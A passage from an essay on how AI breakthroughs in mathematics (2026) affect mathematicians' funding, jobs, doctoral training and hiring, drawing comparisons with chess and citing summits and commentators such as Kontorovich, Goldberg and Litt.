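The work on the Riemann proof fits the second reason better. AI systems wrote both long prose accounts, rewrote the code and helped with the checks. Rubinstein, Adriazola and Naskręcki were mainly the first serious readers, and they shared their study notes. Their knowledge mattered because a beginner directing the same programs could not have told a real explanation from one that only sounded plausible, or known which thirteen statements were still missing.

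Better models could remove much of that need for expert supervision, since Rubinstein would not have to find the gaps in a proof if the program reliably marked them itself. Rubinstein would still have the same reason to read the proof, though. Bryna Kra, one of the organizers of the Leiden Declaration, told The Washington Post that a proof nobody understands "doesn't become adopted as part of the literature". If mathematicians keep to that standard, somebody will always have to understand the proofs, but a very good machine tutor could make that much quicker than it is now.

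## Who pays mathematicians, and what is happening to jobs and training

Whether AI displaces mathematicians depends on the universities and governments that pay them. The profession already shows signs of strain, mostly among students and people without permanent jobs, but AI is only one of several possible causes.

### Where the money comes from

Few people are paid only to do mathematics. In the years before 2026, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted two or three thousand people with the job title "mathematician", many of them in the federal government, and roughly 50,000 people who taught mathematics at colleges and universities. Research mathematicians are hard to count from these figures because many of the teachers do no research, and many people with doctorates in mathematics work as software engineers, data scientists or traders.

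The gap between the two counts still suggests that teaching pays for most of the profession. In the comments on the Substack newsletter of David Bessis, a mathematician who writes about AI, one professor guesses that the public assumes mathematicians get paid to teach, "which, to be fair, is true". The share is hard to calculate because an American professor's salary usually covers nine months of teaching, research and committee work together. A grant from the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main federal funder of pure mathematics, typically adds up to two months of summer pay. A professor who loses the grant loses that pay but keeps the job. Doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers are more exposed because their pay may depend on a grant.

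Most chess professionals also earn part of their living by teaching, as coaches. But a university keeps paying its mathematicians during the months when they are stuck on a problem, while tournaments give chess players no such steady income.

Governments created many of the research posts in mathematics for reasons of their own. *Lessons from Chess* (Leykekhman, 2026) describes how the Cold War brought money and attention to both chess and mathematics. The National Defense Education Act of 1958 paid for graduate fellowships, and the number of American institutions awarding mathematics doctorates rose from 71 in the early 1950s to 159 in the early 1970s. Universities awarded 160 doctorates in mathematics and statistics in 1949–50 and about 2,000 in 2019–20. Kontorovich, a number theorist at Rutgers University, says that even before AI the vast majority of people with these doctorates never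 became tenured professors.

Leykekhman, a mathematician, expects governments and universities to reconsider this support soon. Defenders of pure mathematics often say that if one percent of it proves useful, that part pays for the rest. Leykekhman calls this claim unsupported and asks what pure mathematicians are producing, now that almost anybody can generate papers with AI. He does not see the same danger for people who work on real-world problems, because those problems stay hard even with AI's help and there is always a more realistic model to build.

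Etingof and Gerovitch are more hopeful about funding. Donors have endowed a noticeable share of mathematics posts, and universities generally cannot spend those gifts on anything else. Universities also change slowly, and students kept coming to lectures after excellent free ones appeared online. These are good reasons to expect current professors to keep their posts, but they are less reassuring for a student who will need a new post in 2032, because a department can shrink by not replacing people who retire.

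### Would students still pay for human teachers?

*The Dialectical Theorem* (Koberda and Kontorovich, 2026) sets out a careful argument that AI could surpass mathematicians without displacing them. In this dialogue, Thomas Koberda, of the University of Virginia, plays the worrier, and Alex Kontorovich argues that mathematicians will keep their jobs.

They start by granting that AI alone can solve any problem that a person and an AI can solve together, which they call the Solved Axiom. They extend it to explaining results and choosing the next questions. Kontorovich also grants, for the sake of argument, that all outside funding for human research disappears, including money from industry and philanthropy. He then assumes that people who can think deeply lead richer lives, that pure mathematics is one of the best ways to learn to think deeply, and that most people who want to learn it will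 want to learn it from other people. He concludes that students will pay universities to teach them, and that the universities will need experts.

The argument depends mainly on the assumption about human teachers. Kontorovich's main evidence is the pandemic, when schools put live human teachers on screens and most pupils disliked it. He also mentions the disappointing record of massive open online courses. Both examples show that people dislike learning alone at a screen, but not that students in a room together would object to being taught by a machine while a cheaper human tutor kept them company. Koberda raises a related doubt, that a future AI might be such good company that even people who distrust it would feel it understood them.

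A pessimistic reader on Bessis's Substack thinks ordinary chatbots are already a threat, because GPT-5.4 could replace an undergraduate lecturer and students who cheat with AI destroy the value of a degree as a signal to employers. The professor who said that mathematicians get paid to teach had already attributed falling demand for college much more to the shrinking number of young people than to AI.

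Kontorovich expects competition to protect mathematics departments, because some universities will close theirs and do worse, and others will see the result and keep theirs. Koberda answers that this could take decades, long enough to break the chain of people who teach one another mathematics, and that it works only if universities don't all make the same mistake at once. As an example of how the mistake might start, he cites the University of Chicago, which considered replacing large parts of its foreign-language teaching with ChatGPT, although it apparently did not go ahead.

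Even if Kontorovich is right, his argument only supports keeping professors employed, and they could still lose research time. A university that no longer received grants could keep its experts and double their teaching.

### What has changed so far

It is too early to measure what AI has done to hiring or doctoral admissions. The results that alarmed mathematicians came between May and November 2026. Most American universities choose doctoral students in the winter and fill many academic posts by the spring, so the first people to apply with those results in mind are applying now. The University of Chicago's application deadline for doctorates starting in autumn 2027 was December 3, according to its *Mathematics PhD Program* page. Official counts of doctorates and jobs will take at least another year.

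Doctoral programmes were shrinking before the breakthroughs. In "Knowledge Collapse", Harris puts the number of American mathematics PhD places lost this year at 200, equivalent to about a tenth of the doctorates awarded annually, and blames cuts to graduate programmes. Universities would have decided on most of those places before the unit distance conjecture was resolved in May. Harris mentions the figure in passing, to point out that the market value of the companies working on AI and mathematics would pay for 200 doctorates every year for five centuries.

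Funding was already uncertain in 2025, for political reasons. The White House proposed cutting the NSF's budget by more than half. That summer the agency suspended hundreds of grants at the University of California, Los Angeles, including Tao's, in a dispute over alleged discrimination on campus, until a judge ordered it to restore them. Brown University, whose graduate school had paused admissions in six departments, cited uncertain federal funding, a difficult academic job market and wider doubts about the value of higher education in a review of its doctoral programmes. None of these reasons is specific to mathematics or AI.

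Dartmouth College's mathematics PhD programme is not accepting applications for 2027–28, but it is unclear whether AI is the cause. Leykekhman presents the pause as a sign of the uncertainty facing the subject. The Guarini School, which runs Dartmouth's graduate programmes, gives no reason for it. The mathematics department recently welcomed just five new doctoral students, and a programme that small might pause admissions for many reasons.

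Some mathematicians have moved to AI companies, including Alpöge to Anthropic and Tsimerman to OpenAI, though no one seems to have counted these moves. AI companies also have ties to training. *All Quiet on the AI Front* (Defant, Hodges and Kravitz, 2026), a paper about a summer research programme for undergraduates in Duluth, Minnesota, discloses that Colin Defant of Harvard began a residency at the company Axiom Math while co-writing it. The paper also discloses that Axiom gave the 2026 programme an unrestricted donation, and says this did not affect how the programme ran. The moves show that a few companies will currently pay for mathematical skill, which is the opposite of displacement, but a company that hires mathematicians to improve its models may need fewer of them once the models improve.

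*What Happens to Mathematicians When AI Can Do the Math?*, an essay on the website of the mathematics department at Washington University in St. Louis, suggests that AI will make some mathematical positions more valuable and others fragile. The little evidence there is fits this, since Anthropic and OpenAI are recruiting while graduate programmes shrink. An average for the whole profession could therefore look stable even as the profession became much harder to enter.

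### The White House report

A government can cut research funding because it believes machines will do the work, whether or not they can. In August, Understanding AI described a recent White House report that argued for moving resources away from "legacy" research institutions and used AI in mathematics as a case study. Harris and another scholar, Rodrigo Ochigame, had pointed the reporter to the White House report as an example of rhetoric that might lead to cuts.

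The report shows what officials are prepared to argue, but it is not evidence that any mathematician has lost a grant because of AI. The administration wanted to cut the NSF's budget before AI had solved a famous open problem, so if grants for mathematics fall in 2027, officials may cite AI for a cut they would have made anyway.

Bessis similarly tells a reader who thinks the companies' claims are inflated that such claims can harm mathematicians even if the facts don't justify them. Students, university presidents and ministers act on what they have heard. Most of them cannot judge whether AI can build a theory, but they have heard that it proved the Riemann hypothesis.

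### Why doctoral students have lost their problems

Doctoral students learn research by working on an unsolved problem that their supervisor thinks a beginner can finish. They learn a technique, try it, fail, find out why, and eventually have something new to write down.

In May, Gowers gave some research questions to GPT-5.5 Pro, then OpenAI's strongest public model. In under two hours it extended a result by Isaac Rajagopal, a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Gowers judged the extension worth a "perfectly reasonable chapter in a combinatorics PhD", though it relied heavily on Rajagopal's ideas. He concluded that supervisors could no longer start students on "gentle problems", because newcomers would now have to prove something beyond AI's ability rather than just something new.

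Häggström's *A paradigm shift in mathematics* quotes these remarks and goes further. In May he guessed that within six to twelve months any doctoral student who wanted to could produce an acceptable thesis in a week. In 2023 he had suggested that AI might write a passable thesis unaided within a couple of years, which was slightly too early. His new guess looks reasonable after October's First Proof tests, in which one system solved nine of ten unpublished research problems, though people had already chosen the problems.

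Goldberg thinks AI has made it "very difficult, and probably impossible" to find suitable problems for students and young mathematicians. The next model may do in minutes what would take a student four years. Problems too deep for AI to solve are likely to take decades, but a student needs to finish within a few years. Yet the profession still judges young mathematicians by the open problems they have solved.

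She expects this period, which she calls a "mop-up", to last about 20 years. Tenured professors like her can spend it trying to understand things. She says many young people are leaving, though she gives no figures, and she doesn't blame them. She believes that further progress after the mop-up will need new human ideas, which AI may never supply, and she worries that progress will stop if nobody has trained the people who could have had them.

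Her forecast depends on that belief about AI, which not everyone shares. Borretti and Baker, for example, expect machines to match or exceed human creativity. If they are right, a break in training would still lead people to lose their understanding of mathematics, as in Gowers's pandemic story, but it would not stop new mathematics from appearing.

Undergraduate research has a milder version of the same problem. The staff at Duluth look for student projects by going through all the new preprints in combinatorics and related subjects. Defant and colleagues write that the number and nature of these papers are changing so dramatically that they may soon have to stop doing this. They suggest, perhaps not entirely seriously, that an AI assistant could do the first sorting.

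### What young chess players do

Young people still train at chess even though engines can solve every exercise better than they can. Both players in this year's world championship match are 20 years old. They were born around the time that Deep Fritz beat Kramnik, so engines have been better than the best humans for as long as they have played.

Chess pupils benefit from solving puzzles whose solutions have been known for years. To measure a pupil's skill, organizers have the pupil play other people, with neither player using an engine, so the resulting rating compares people only with people.

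Mathematics students learn this way until the end of their coursework. They solve problems with known answers, sit supervised exams, and in some cases compete in the Olympiad. A thesis, however, has to contain a result that no person or machine has already proved. Chess players earn their ratings against other people, but a doctoral student in effect has to outdo the machines to earn a degree.

Kontorovich thinks students can keep training in the old way if the purpose is clear. He compares AI to a forklift, which is sensible for loading a truck but absurd for a bench press. He considers using AI to solve a hard thesis problem to be like loading the truck, and using it for homework to be like taking the forklift to the gym. Koberda replies that the line is harder for students themselves to see, and that they have to learn from their supervisors when they are handing over too much to AI. He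 mentions an idea that is gaining support, to train students in two modes, one without AI and one with it.

The comparison with chess supports this idea only in part. A junior chess player gets a result from every game and may play a hundred rated games in a year. A doctoral student working without AI would wait four or five years for a judgment from one supervisor and a few examiners, and nobody could be sure the student had not used AI. Tournament organizers will still want human winners, but Goldberg's student needs an employer who wants a human mathematician.

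### Advice on doctoral training

Twenty-four mathematicians met at Harvard on September 17 and 18 to discuss what doctoral programmes should do about AI (Harvard Center of Mathematical Sciences and Applications, *Summit on PhD Math Education in the Age of AI*, 2026). Litt, Wood, Kra and Vakil took part, and a panel of graduate students and postdocs spoke to the group. The group published non-binding recommendations as a starting point for each department's own discussion.

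In *Mathematics Graduate Training in the Age of AI* (2026), David Glickenstein of the University of Arizona asks what a programme should assess when students can use AI to appear fluent in mathematics they don't understand. He would let students use tools as long as they take responsibility for the mathematics. Students could always cheat by paying someone to do the work, but AI makes the same deception available to everyone.

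In October a group of symplectic geometers published Proofs and Prompts' *Recommendations on the use of AI for PhD students and supervisors* (2026). They think AI has affected doctoral students most, both professionally and psychologically, and they admit that their advice may soon be out of date. They hold that mathematicians must remain the only judges of which questions matter and which results are interesting.

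Manuel Rivera, who supervises PhD students at Purdue University, now requires them to disclose whether and how they use AI in their studies and research. In *Statement on AI usage for PhD students*, Rivera (2026) argues that students need mathematical maturity to evaluate AI output, and that they acquire it by getting stuck on problems alone. If students are honest, disclosure lets him notice when one of them has skipped that stage.

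### Hiring people for what they can explain

Papers used to be decent evidence that their authors understood mathematics, but publication in a journal may stop being evidence of that. Baker, who sits on several editorial boards, sees a consensus forming that journals should judge the mathematics and ignore how much of it came from AI. He asks who will then judge the person. Goldberg instead thinks journals should refuse papers whose main contributions came from AI, although she knows this gives authors a reason to lie about using it.

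She suggests that hiring committees judge candidates by how well they explain and understand mathematics, as shown in lectures, interviews and recommendations. Her department can't interview all its applicants, so she also suggests that committees limit the number of papers they consider and ask applicants to describe their contribution. *Hostages* (2026) similarly calls for putting quality before quantity when choosing doctoral students and filling posts.

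Kontorovich would judge job candidates by questioning them. He says absorbing a deep piece of mathematics takes three to five years, but a few minutes of questions at a job talk are enough to show that the speaker hasn't done it. Etingof and Gerovitch also want committees to rely on talks, discussion and mentoring rather than treat papers alone as decisive.

Of the proposals mathematicians have made, this most closely resembles a chess tournament, because the candidate answers other people in a room without a machine. Unlike a chess game, though, a talk has no clear result, so the audience has to judge it. Koberda warns that committees might reward native English speakers for their eloquence, or let a handful of people decide what counts as good taste. Kontorovich agrees that committees can't remove all such advantages. He trusts that departments that hire for charm will fall in the rankings,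 but rankings change slowly and depend partly on reputation.

The most detailed proposals came from a second Harvard meeting, on October 22 and 23, where 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry discussed research. In Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), they recommend that the profession stop giving most of the credit to whoever proves a result first, especially if AI can produce the argument with little work. They also recommend that departments:

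- credit people who find their own proof, or make real partial progress, even if an AI result overlaps with it;
- treat turning a machine's proof into readable mathematics as an important contribution;
- ask job applicants for evidence of how they communicate, such as explanatory videos;
- consider accepting research statements that say nothing about future plans;
- make it easier for staff and students to move between universities and industry.

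In a research statement, a young mathematician normally has to tell a committee which problems they will work on for the next five years. In its suggestion about these statements, the group accepts that nobody can honestly say at present. It also admits that the new evaluation methods may mean more work for the faculty who use them.

In *Will AI kill off the mathematician?*, Ball (2026) reports that mathematicians at the Royal Society in London were also reconsidering that same month what they value in a researcher, and favoured understanding proofs over finding them. In the Netherlands, Brune and van Erven (2026) wrote *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI* as a draft for a workshop on December 4. Following Tao, they argue that careers, prizes and doctoral programmes developed when proofs were scarce.

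So far these are proposals. No university seems to have announced that it now hires or promotes mathematicians by the new standards, and Rivera's rule covers only one supervisor's students. Bessis has found that many mathematicians praise teaching and exposition but favour theorem-proving when they hire. He adds that there are few prizes or prestigious careers for anything else. A student who followed the reformers' advice this autumn and wrote a beautiful exposition instead of proving a new theorem would be taking a real career risk.

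Litt's deeper objection to some of these reforms is that models improve much faster than universities change. He thinks it would be unwise to reward exposition, asking questions and building theories just because AI is arguably still worse than people at them. By the time committees had learned to reward good exposition, AI might write it better than the candidates. He would plan for AI to be better at everything, and adjust later if it isn't.

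Litt favours judging candidates on their understanding rather than on output of any kind. Even if a machine can explain a theorem well, a committee still has to question the candidate to find out whether they understand it. These reforms help departments choose between candidates, but they don't create jobs, which depend on employers wanting people who understand theorems.

### The futures discussed at OpenAI

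Litt presented the worst case at the August meeting in OpenAI's offices. In it, AI produces so much advanced mathematics that there is little reason to keep human experts. He told The Washington Post that there might be "no high-quality mathematics research" and that human expertise might be "totally lost", though he considers this outcome unlikely.

Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI who helped organize the meeting, told the newspaper that mathematics might become more like software engineering, with AI helping hundreds of people work on one problem. Most mathematics papers have only a few authors, but Lean makes larger collaborations feasible because a computer checks the work, so contributors don't have to trust one another's. Around ninety people and their coding agents worked this way on Masullo's draft in November. They were volunteers, though, and demand for such teams depends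 on how much of the work the agents leave to people.

Mathematics might also become more like physics, with researchers pooling immense resources for the hardest problems and using AI models much as physicists use particle accelerators. Governments have paid for that kind of science for decades. But governments and universities fund the big accelerators and share access to them, whereas private companies own the strongest AI models. Baker worries that only people with access to expensive computing will be able to do leading research. Funding mathematics like physics might support well-paid teams at a few centres but leave out mathematicians at small colleges who need only time and a blackboard.

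Bubeck also described a possible future in which mathematicians resemble museum curators, selecting from what AI has discovered. Gowers imagined something similar but doubted that people would stay better than AI at selecting for long. Museums still employ human curators, partly because the public pays to see what they choose, but the audience for a curated collection of theorems would mostly be other mathematicians.

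The meeting also considered whether mathematicians should turn to AI safety, as Tsimerman has. Etingof and Gerovitch list it among the areas where mathematicians may find work. Nobody knows how many people the field could absorb. Bubeck and Tsimerman both work for a company that would be one of the employers. Leykekhman expects the technology companies to lose interest in mathematics soon, as IBM lost interest in chess and dismantled Deep Blue after its win. Litt thinks mathematicians shouldn't count on this, because the models will still be there after the companies move on, as chess engines were after IBM did.
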